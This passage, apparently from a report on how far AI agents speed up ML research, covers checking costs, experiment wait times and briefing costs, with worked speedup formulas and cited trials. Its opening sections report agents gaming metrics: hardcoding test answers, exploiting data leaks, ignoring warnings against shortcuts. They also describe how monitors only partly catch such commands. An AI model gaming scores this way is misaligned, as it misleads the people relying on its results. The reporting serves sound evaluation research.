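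Other agents found shortcuts in the data. On one set of maths problems, an agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak teacher. When the task was to predict whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the behaviour only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

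Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The remaining methods were real, but a high score didn't guarantee that a method was generally useful. The best method scored 0.94 on a maths dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset that the agents had not used to develop it. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. That was a single attempt with simple scoring, so other methods might still transfer.

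Better checks can prevent some gaming. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex three runs each to write a program that identifies Quran verses in imperfect transcripts of recitations. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because Codex had written the verse numbers for individual recordings into its programs. Each of its final programs contained between 19 and 41 of these answers, while Claude Code's contained none. The researchers had made this easy by scoring the agents on the same recordings they were working with and printing the correct answer after each mistake.

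In a second round, the researchers held back 107 recordings for a final test, stopped printing the answers, told the agents about the test and isolated each run from the others. The memorised answers disappeared. The researchers made all four changes together, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. Codex identified and divided the verses in the held-back recordings slightly better than Claude did, so an agent that exploits a weak check may do good work under a stronger one. The best program has since replaced one that people built by hand over several months.

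Asking an agent not to cheat seems to help much less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks that contained shortcuts. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up the usual value for that source instead of learning to predict it, which worked on the public test but failed on new sources. Across the tasks, the agents gamed the score in 57% of runs. An explicit warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only six percentage points, and most of the agents had usually recognised that something was wrong with their method. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

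It isn't clear that newer models engage in reward hacking less. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit AI safety institute MIRI, describes the evidence on whether more capable models do it more often as mixed.

Metric gaming also takes time to catch. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could find the commands that gamed the metric in 169 records of agents doing ML research. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which gamed the metric. The best monitor scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers had inserted the gaming in 128 of the records, so real cases may be easier or harder to spot. Someone who can't rely on a monitor has to read the record themselves, which adds to v.

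### When checking is harder than producing

The case for delegation usually assumes that checking is easier than producing, but there are clear exceptions. Wei himself points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Many ML proposals are similar. "Add more legal documents to the training data and the model will reason better" takes ten seconds to write and could take weeks of computing to test.

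A more theoretical objection is that people often justify the assumption that checking is easier than solving with problems chosen for being easy to check, such as sudoku, passwords or equations. These examples are weak evidence that the assumption holds generally. For some problems, checking is harder than solving. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

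The usual reply is that a person who delegates work doesn't need to be able to check every possible answer. They can reject an answer that is too complicated to follow and ask for a simpler one, or ask for evidence with the answer, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. They can also have a second AI look for mistakes, since confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it.

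This reply works well for everyday coding, but confirming one bug doesn't show that there are no others. Counting 10,000 examples shows that a loader worked on one dataset, but not that it will never lose an example from an unseen file. Many important claims in ML are this broad, such as the claim that a change to training made nothing else worse. An agent working to pass a limited set of tests may also leave its mistakes in the places the tests don't cover.

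### The data loader with a two-hour check

In the base example the researcher checks the loader in 25 minutes. Suppose instead that nobody knows how many examples the dataset should contain and there are no tests, so the researcher has to read the code and compare samples with the original files by hand. This takes 120 minutes. Everything else stays the same:

human time with AI = 20 + 120 + 0.5 × 240 = 260 minutes

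speedup = 240 ÷ 260 ≈ 0.92

The researcher would have finished sooner without the agent, even though the agent is as capable as before. With these numbers, delegation saves time only if checking takes less than 100 minutes.

A long check limits how much a better agent can help. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time and the check still took two hours, the task would take 164 minutes in total. The speedup would be about 1.46, almost the same as in the base example, where the agent succeeds only half the time. Even an agent that never failed would give a speedup of only 1.71, because the researcher would still spend 20 minutes explaining the task and two hours checking the result. After a few correct loaders in a row, the researcher will be tempted to skip the check, and will then miss the first bad one.

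It may be better to spend time making the check faster. Suppose the researcher takes an hour to write a test that brings the checking time back down to 25 minutes. The first loader then takes 225 minutes, including the hour spent on the test, for a speedup of 1.07, so the test has already saved more time than it took to write. Later loaders that can use the same test return to a speedup of 1.45.

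An agent might write the test too, so better models may make more results easy to check. But creating good checks is still difficult for AI. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build benchmarks for AI research agents. When it worked alone, its best benchmark was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83 when a person had given the agent a one-sentence instruction, and 66 when the agent had detailed instructions and carefully chosen source material. Broken benchmarks also produce low scores, so Li and colleagues used an AI reviewer to look for defects. In one case, it found that files available to the test-taker gave away the answers.

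### Questions for rating a task

Someone deciding whether to delegate a piece of ML work can estimate its verifiability by asking:

- **Would two competent people agree on whether the result is good?** If they wouldn't, an automatic score will capture only part of what matters.
- **Can the agent run the check while it works?** If Greenblatt is right, this matters more than anything else on the list. A failed check should also make it reasonably clear what to fix.
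- **How many minutes of a person's time will the check take, and whose time?** Delegation saves time only if v is less than p × h − s. An hour of the only person who understands the system may also be worth more than an hour of the researcher who delegated the task.
- **How much does the score change when nothing else does?** Running the same experiment twice with different random starting points gives a first idea. If the two results differ by two points, a two-point improvement is weak evidence.
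- **What could still be wrong with a result that passes?** For a data loader, this might be examples in the wrong order, or code that nobody else can maintain.
- **Could the agent raise the score without doing the work?** It may be able to if it can see the test answers, edit the scoring code or submit as often as it likes. A final test on data that the agent has never had access to is the most useful protection.
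- **Would a better check pay for itself?** A test that takes an hour to write may be a waste for a single plot and a bargain for a loader that every later experiment will use.

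## How long an experiment takes to give an answer

Comparing the final scores of two training runs takes a researcher a minute, but both runs have to finish first, which can take two days. The speedup formula leaves out waits like this, which determine how soon the next experiment can start.

### The parts of a feedback loop

One iteration of an ML experiment usually has five steps. The researcher edits the code, waits for enough chips to be free, trains the model, evaluates it on a benchmark, and decides what to change next. AI mainly shortens the editing and sometimes helps with the decision. How long the other three steps take depends mostly on the size of the experiment and the number of chips available.

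Training a model can take anywhere from under two minutes to weeks. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), each experiment gets five minutes on one H100. Training a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, takes around two hours on eight H100s and costs $48, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A full-scale run at a leading company can take weeks on a large cluster.

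In small experiments, the time spent outside training and evaluation matters too. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, had agents improve small training programs. One task allowed at most ten minutes for training and ten for evaluation. A single agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one about every 27 minutes, so more than six minutes of the average trial went to other steps, such as queueing, logging or writing the next edit.

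Noise can also lengthen the loop. Training times and scores vary from run to run, so METR told agents in its speedrun tests to confirm promising changes with eight runs. At about 86 seconds each, eight runs take over 11 minutes when done one after another.

### The limit that waiting sets

In the base example, the data loader takes 4 hours by hand and 2.75 hours of human time with AI. Suppose the researcher needs the loader for an experiment and can't do anything more on the project until the result arrives. If h is the human time without AI, a the human time with AI and w the wait, then:

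elapsed speedup = (h + w) ÷ (a + w)

If AI cut the human time (h) to zero but didn't change the wait (w), the speedup would be (h + w) ÷ w. This is the maximum speedup any agent can achieve without shortening the wait.

| Wait | Elapsed time without AI | Elapsed time with AI | Speedup | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.08 hours | 2.83 hours | 1.44 | 49 |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 3.75 hours | 1.33 | 5 |
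| 48 hours | 52 hours | 50.75 hours | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 3 weeks | 508 hours | 506.75 hours | 1.00 | 1.01 |

These figures ignore the agent's own running time, and including it would make the speedups a little smaller. Working hours can also reduce the speedups. If a researcher starts work at 9 a.m. and AI lets them launch a 12-hour run at 11:45 a.m. instead of 1 p.m., they will still read the result the next morning.

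The researcher does save 75 minutes of work in every row of the table. Someone with several projects could spend that time on another one and get more done each month, even though no single project finishes noticeably sooner. The elapsed speedup matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because every round then adds another wait.

The limit also assumes that the experiment works the first time. Suppose bugs force 30% of 48-hour runs to be repeated, and an agent that tests the code thoroughly reduces this to 10%. If each run is repeated at most once, the average elapsed time falls from 66.4 hours to 55.6, a speedup of about 1.2, well above the 1.08 limit. But if the agent's code is worse than the researcher's and repeats rise from 10% to 20%, the average increases from 56.8 hours to 60.4. Some of the time the agent saves in writing the code is therefore worth spending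 on more careful checks before a long run.

Researchers disagree about how much time bugs waste. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers, who estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had bugs. One expected it to go 5% faster and another 30%, while two thought it could go two to five times as fast. They may disagree partly about what counts as a bug, since the interviews also covered experiments that run perfectly but answer the wrong question. Large runs probably lose less time to coding errors because researchers usually try the code at a small scale first.

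### What agents achieve when the loop is short

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compared agents with human experts on open-ended ML engineering problems. Agents did better than the experts on small time budgets and worse on large ones (METR, 2026), and had not overtaken them on tasks with an eight-hour budget. An agent can probably try several ideas while an expert is still reading the code, but this early lead matters less if the agent then runs out of good ideas.

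METR explains the crossover with a model of apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them faster and more cheaply than a person, but then runs out. Paying for a second agent doesn't help much, because it can reach only the same apples.

The best-known short loop of 2026 is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy built to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that his coding agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. That is about one experiment every four minutes. If each experiment took 48 hours, running 700 in a row would take nearly four years.

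Fewer than 3% of those experiments produced an improvement, and success rates elsewhere are similarly low. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 45 changes from 1,197 trials on three small training tasks. They reduced the error measure on one task by 0.81% and the training time on another by 4.59%. On the third, they raised a benchmark score by 38.7%, largely by making the code faster and using the time saved to train on more data. So many failed trials would probably be impractical for a researcher who had to wait two days for each one.

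Quick results are useful only if they inform the next attempt. Ning and colleagues tested this by comparing a team of agents that could see the records of earlier trials with one that could see only the current best score. In 200 trials, the team with the records found 16 improvements, while the team without them found three. The team without records also hit the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19% for the other team, because its agents kept repeating a mistake that others had already made. Each setup was run only once, but the difference is large.

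Agents did less well in METR's speedrun tests because they started from code that people had been improving for almost two years. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR repeated the measurements, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1%. By that estimate, people would match Opus 4.8's speedup for $3,300 and GPT-5.5's for $2,300, both far below the agents' budgets.

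The human cost is very uncertain. If 1% costs people $10,000, the figure for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the figure falls to $120. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but thought most of what the agents explored was "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster data loader by GPT-5.5, which cut training time by an estimated 0.4%.

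Newer models seem to take longer to run out of ideas. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, two agents worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. They did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and got down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. That 2% improvement took around 14,000 chip-hours.

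The company later ran 18 models on the task, 153 times in all. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best result came from Claude Fable 5, which cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 3,010 in 24 hours and to 2,726 after 8.7 days. After the first day, it took more than a week to save about as many steps again, so progress slowed a lot but did not plateau early as it did with the apple-picking model. The result was still short of a claimed human record of 2,600 steps, and the leading models mostly found techniques already known, according to Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

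### Running experiments in parallel

The simplest way to deal with slow experiments is to run many at once. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for automating the later stages of model training, an agent starts a job and keeps working while it runs. METR gave its speedrun agents a similar setup with 32 chips, and in its experience they used up their budget for model use about twice as fast as on eight chips.

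Ning and colleagues found that ten specialist agents working in parallel completed 18.15 trials an hour, eight times as many as a single agent. The speedup was less than tenfold because the agents shared chips, a queue and a common record of results. At these rates, 200 trials take 11 hours instead of 88.

The chips used to run experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's speedrun tests, though METR thinks its agents used the chips inefficiently.

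Results from one experiment also can't inform the design of others that start at the same time. If all 200 trials had started at once, every agent would have been in much the same position as the team without records. Parallel agents may also repeat each other's ideas. Ten agents with identical instructions found 10 improvements in 200 trials, fewer than the single agent's 14, although their best score was slightly better. Ten agents with different specialisms found 16.

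Running more experiments also produces more lucky results. If a researcher tries a hundred useless changes and keeps the one with the best score, that change will look like an improvement. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress this way, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final code. Repeating the best runs solves this problem but uses some of the time that parallel work saved.

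AI makes parallel work easier to prepare, and an agent can help more when there is more human work for each wait. Suppose a researcher writes loaders for ten different datasets and then launches ten 48-hour runs together. The loaders take 40 hours of human time by hand or 27.5 hours with AI. Including the 48-hour wait, the elapsed speedup is 88 ÷ 75.5, or 1.17, compared with 1.02 for a single loader.

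### Proxy experiments that may not hold at scale

A proxy experiment is a small experiment that researchers run to predict the result of a large one that needs much more compute. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each of which needs the same preparation as the data loader. With AI, testing all ten in turn takes 507.5 hours using 48-hour runs and 37.5 hours using one-hour proxies. A full run of the most promising idea brings the proxy total to 85.5 hours, which is still almost six times as fast, provided that the idea chosen from the proxy results is the right one.

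Researchers already run small experiments routinely. Several researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI would help more with small experiments than with large ones, because a small experiment often takes longer to code than to run. Their estimates of the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to a factor of ten.

Some results from small models have transferred to larger ones. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes from autoresearch to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Muon, now a widely used optimiser, was first developed for the NanoGPT speedrun. But Karpathy's larger model was still fairly small, and Muon is one success from a contest with dozens of records, so we can't tell from these examples how often results from small models hold up.

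Some methods fail in small tests because they need a capable model. A researcher in Forethought's interviews suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, works on GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2. A team that tested it only on GPT-2 would drop a very useful method and might never discover the mistake. The opposite mistake, keeping a method that works only in small tests, is easier to catch because the full run exposes it.

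A short run can also favor changes that help only short runs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents ran 75 experiments on a small language model and found seven improvements. Slightly more than half of the total gain came from halving the amount of text the model processed before each update, which roughly doubled the number of updates. Extra updates may help a lot when a model trains for a few minutes, but the same change might do nothing at full scale, where a model trains for weeks and already gets a great many updates.

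METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), as in the speedrun, probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Whether an improvement carries over to larger models probably also depends on the type of change. A data loader that delivers the same examples faster should help at any size as long as loading data is what slows the run down, but a learning rate tuned to reach an exact score in 90 seconds is much less likely to help at other sizes. Researchers can compromise by testing an idea at several sizes to see whether the gain shrinks as the model grows, but each extra size adds to the cost and the wait.

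### Stopping early or not running the experiment

Researchers can also stop a run as soon as it looks hopeless. If half of all 48-hour runs stop after 12 hours, the average wait falls to 30 hours. Together with the time saved on the data loader, this gives an elapsed speedup of 52 ÷ 32.75, or 1.59. This also exceeds the 1.08 limit, because the wait itself is shorter.

People can stop unpromising runs early without AI, but an agent can watch every run all night. Several of Forethought's interviewees expected constant monitoring to make experiments more efficient. However, stopping early can cut off runs that start slowly and finish well. A lower learning rate, for example, may look worse for most of a run and end up ahead. A rule for stopping early is a prediction, so someone should occasionally let a seemingly hopeless run finish to check how often the rule is wrong.

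Predicting a result and skipping the experiment is even quicker. Models can now predict some results, which can help a team decide which experiments to run first. If a wrong prediction stops the team from running an experiment, the error is hard to detect because nobody sees the actual result.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

If agents reduce the time researchers spend working on each experiment, each researcher should be able to run more of them. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex rose over the same period.

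OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew significantly, so the cause of the increase is unclear. With more chips, jobs spend less time in the queue, and people can run more experiments without help from AI. Agents could also have made the new chips easier to use, so that neither alone would have produced the whole increase. Comparing researchers who had similar access to chips but used Codex to different degrees would help separate the two effects, though heavier users may differ in other ways.

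The count also treats a five-minute test and a week-long run as one experiment each. In August, security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model moved some work to other models. If the experiments on those models were smaller, that alone could have raised the count.

Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips freed by the same restrictions. In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that fall. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting, although it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

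OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Most of the five people Forethought interviewed agreed, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments. But their estimates of how much faster progress would be with 900 times as much thinking ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times. The interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and spoke before coding agents were in common use. More recently, Epoch AI has reported that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, including tests of whether new algorithms work at larger scale.

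People who work with very short runs see it differently. METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. The latency limit would predict this, because human work takes up most of the loop when the wait is only two minutes.

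An AI can shorten the experiment loop without having good ideas. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) recommends training models to write experiment code, fix small problems when launching runs and flag results that look wrong. These skills are easier to train than the ability to judge ideas, because the evidence that an idea was good may arrive long after someone had it.

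How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips is still guesswork. Kwa's calculation used a formula in which adding labour increases progress without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines another standard formula, in which a parameter called ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30 times. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, changing ρ to −1 lowers that limit to 2. The post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

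## What the AI must be told before it can start

Setting up a training run takes longer if an agent needs a lot of explanation first, though the run itself takes the same time whoever sets it up. In the base example, the researcher explains the data loader in 20 minutes. That is plausible when the agent can find everything else it needs in the project's files, such as the format of the dataset and an older loader to copy, but often some of that information isn't in any file.

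### What the files leave out

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on easy arithmetic problems before hard ones and needs a data loader for the experiment. Loaders usually shuffle their examples because most training works better that way, so an agent told only to "write a loader for the arithmetic dataset" will probably shuffle them too. The code will run without errors and return every example exactly once, but the shuffling will ruin the experiment, which depends on the order. One sentence about the purpose would have prevented this, but a researcher who has been thinking about the order for a month may not notice leaving it out.

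People who have worked on a codebase for years know things that nobody wrote down. They may know that another team's evaluation script calls a function that looks unused, or that an ugly workaround is there because the obvious fix once broke something else. The code rarely shows why someone rejected the alternatives.

Failed runs often leave even less behind. If a team tried reading its data straight from network storage and the whole cluster slowed down, somebody probably deleted the code and told a few colleagues. An agent that finds no record of this may suggest the same thing a few months later. Ning and colleagues' agents found far more improvements when they could read about earlier trials.

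Specification cost is the human time needed to tell an AI what is wanted, including background it doesn't have. Typing is only part of it. The researcher also has to work out what the agent is missing, remember it correctly and check that it is still true. (Some of what experts know can't be put into words at all, which is a separate problem.)

### The data loader with a 90-minute brief

Suppose the new loader has to fit into a large, old codebase, and writing down everything relevant takes 90 minutes instead of 20. The other numbers in the base example stay the same:

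human time with AI = 90 + 25 + 0.5 × 240 = 235 minutes

speedup = 240 ÷ 235 ≈ 1.02

The researcher saves five minutes but may have done the hardest part of the job themselves, because describing how a data loader should handle every awkward case is more or less designing it.

The calculation changes if the researcher can use the brief again. When the same 90 minutes of writing covers ten similar loaders, each loader's share is nine minutes:

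human time with AI = 9 + 25 + 0.5 × 240 = 154 minutes

speedup = 240 ÷ 154 ≈ 1.56

This assumes the brief covers all ten loaders completely. If each one also needs ten minutes of explanation, the speedup is about 1.46, almost the same as in the base example. Even if one brief fully covered a thousand loaders, the speedup would be only about 1.66, because checking and failures still take 145 minutes per loader.

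### METR's early-2025 trial

Early experiments on AI and programming mostly used tasks that needed little background. Peng and colleagues found a 56% speedup from AI when programmers wrote a basic web server. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance on projects that developers knew far better than the AI did.

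Researchers at METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their own project for five years on average and had made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether they could use AI. Because they had described the jobs before the coin flip, they couldn't choose different work for the two conditions.

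When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by ML experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
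| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers believed AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, but the measured speedup was 0.84. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial provides reasonable evidence that AI slowed the developers down but little evidence of exactly how much.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about how AI would change the time needed. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

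In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, perhaps because they valued the ease or still believed it made them faster.

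### What may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warn against relying heavily on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

Two of the five concern what the developers already knew. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they needed to look up little. One developer said that on a specialised part of the code that he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". The tools could help a lot on unfamiliar work. A developer who was using Git hooks for the first time (scripts that run automatically when someone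 saves a change to a project) thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

The developers also relied on knowledge that wasn't in the repository. One said that AI behaved like someone new to the project and made edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The model lacked this information, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it. The evidence for this factor comes entirely from what developers said, so it is weaker than the evidence on familiarity.

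In the speedup formula, undocumented context raises s or lowers p, while familiarity lowers h, the time the person would have needed without AI. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to write the data loader, whether from the start or after the agent fails. With the other numbers from the base example, the human time with AI is 20 + 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 minutes, and the speedup is 0.80. The agent is no worse than before, but the expert needs much less time without it. Developers with five years on a project work fast and also know a lot that isn't documented, so the trial can't show how much each factor contributed.

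The other three likely factors were the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and too much optimism about AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. Optimism matters because using AI was optional, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

Lack of practice with Cursor is a popular alternative explanation, and the evidence on it is thin. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told the researchers that their own experience was actually more than 100 hours, not the figure they had first reported. Combining the two developers reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

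Becker and colleagues thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they did not claim that it slows down most programmers. Their result also comes from early 2025 models, which are now several generations old.

### METR's late-2025 trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the earlier trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including some that were small or recently started.

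With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

The comparison between the groups is weak evidence against the idea that undocumented context was the main obstacle. Small, new projects have less history to explain, so if the idea were right, the new recruits should have gained more, but they seem to have gained less. The evidence is only weak because the intervals overlap so much.

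METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. By late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join the study for that reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Many participants held back the tasks they most wanted AI for. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

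A trial can miss a large speedup if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to two. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, a speedup of 2.8. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will measure a speedup of 1, meaning AI saved no time.

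After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they couldn't use AI for, and one finished none of them. Others worked on one task while agents worked on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

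*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large speedups, compared with about 6% for the trial as a whole. This suggests that the selection problem may be hiding a useful gain, but not an enormous one. However, the correction depends on how much AI speeds up the missing tasks, which the trial couldn't measure.

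### How much guidance agents need in 2026

Some agents can now do a lot of work from a short brief. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that he got 3 to 12 months of useful work from an hour or two of written guidance in his two large software projects. At 160 working hours a month, writing the guidance took less than 0.5% of the time a person would have needed to do the work.

His projects were unusually easy to specify because an agent could measure its own progress. He also found agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software. An agent can run the old program to find out what the new one should do, so it needs much less explanation. A researcher with a half-formed idea for an experiment has no comparable reference to give the agent.

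Greenblatt still had to step in during the work, and he expects it would help a lot if a person spent 15 minutes every day or so giving the agents tips. The agents often made mistakes that would be obvious to someone who barely knew the project, because they had lost sight of the larger goal. He also found that they were not very good at acting on advice, so a person may need to repeat a tip.

Most long tasks at OpenAI seem to need similar help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The unaided success rate for these tasks was therefore less than half the overall rate, so if 60% had succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 30% alone. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones, so the true share could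 differ somewhat.

The number of interventions doesn't show how much time they took. One could be a single sentence ("use the other dataset") and another an hour of debugging. Success rates can have the same limitation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 46% figure for two-to-four-hour tasks counts only work that agents finished without human help. The remaining 54% can include both complete failures and tasks that a person rescued in a minute.

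The speedup rises a lot when some failures can be corrected quickly. In the base example, every failure takes 240 minutes of the researcher's time. If half of the failures needed only 15 minutes of correction and rechecking, the average time per failure would drop to 127.5 minutes, the total human time would drop to about 109 minutes, and the speedup would rise from 1.45 to 2.2. Shortening the brief would help less, since even a brief that took no time would give a speedup of only 1.66 at the same success rate. A better brief of the same length would have to raise the success rate from 50% to about 73% to match the gain from quick corrections.

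Agents can also find some of the context themselves. OpenAI researchers heard from colleagues that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, which nobody outside would know. Several teams that held office hours for these problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell. This evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that code can be private and complicated without needing much explanation, as long as the agent can read it and try things out. A possible drawback is that help channels also serve as a written record, so if people stop asking questions there, later agents and colleagues will have less to read.

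### How much the user's expertise matters

The person writing the brief also matters. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. To compare users, Claude read each session and rated the person's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow and spotted the case it got wrong.

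Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was solid evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. The gap appeared in every kind of work and at every level of task value. It was smaller after Anthropic controlled for kind of work, task value, occupation, month and model family, but each step up the expertise scale was still associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output.

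The differences were largest in sessions that ran into trouble, where verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices also gave up on 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experience as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

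These figures are hard to interpret because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise it looked for was how precisely people gave directions, so to some extent the study shows that sessions with precise instructions go better, whoever gives them. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, estimated value and subject matter, but experts may still choose more suitable tasks in ways these controls miss.

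In the early-2025 trial, AI helped least on the work that people knew best. That result is compatible with Anthropic's because the trial measured time and Anthropic measured success. If better instructions raise the agent's success rate to 80% for the expert who can write a data loader in an hour, the human time with AI is 20 + 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 57 minutes, a speedup of only 1.05. Someone who would need four hours gets a speedup of 1.45 even if the agent fails half the time. The people who are best at directing an agent may therefore save the least time on each task.

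Many researchers at fast-growing AI companies are probably somewhere in between. They know their own experiments very well, but other people wrote much of the code they depend on, some of it before they joined.

### Choosing how much to explain

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task can write a full brief, start with a short one and correct the agent as it works, write documentation that many tasks can share, or do the work themselves. The table compares these options for the loader in the old codebase, which would take 90 minutes to explain in full. The success rates and correction times are illustrative.

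| Choice | Time explaining | Success rate | Human time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it oneself | none | n/a | 240 minutes | 1.00 |
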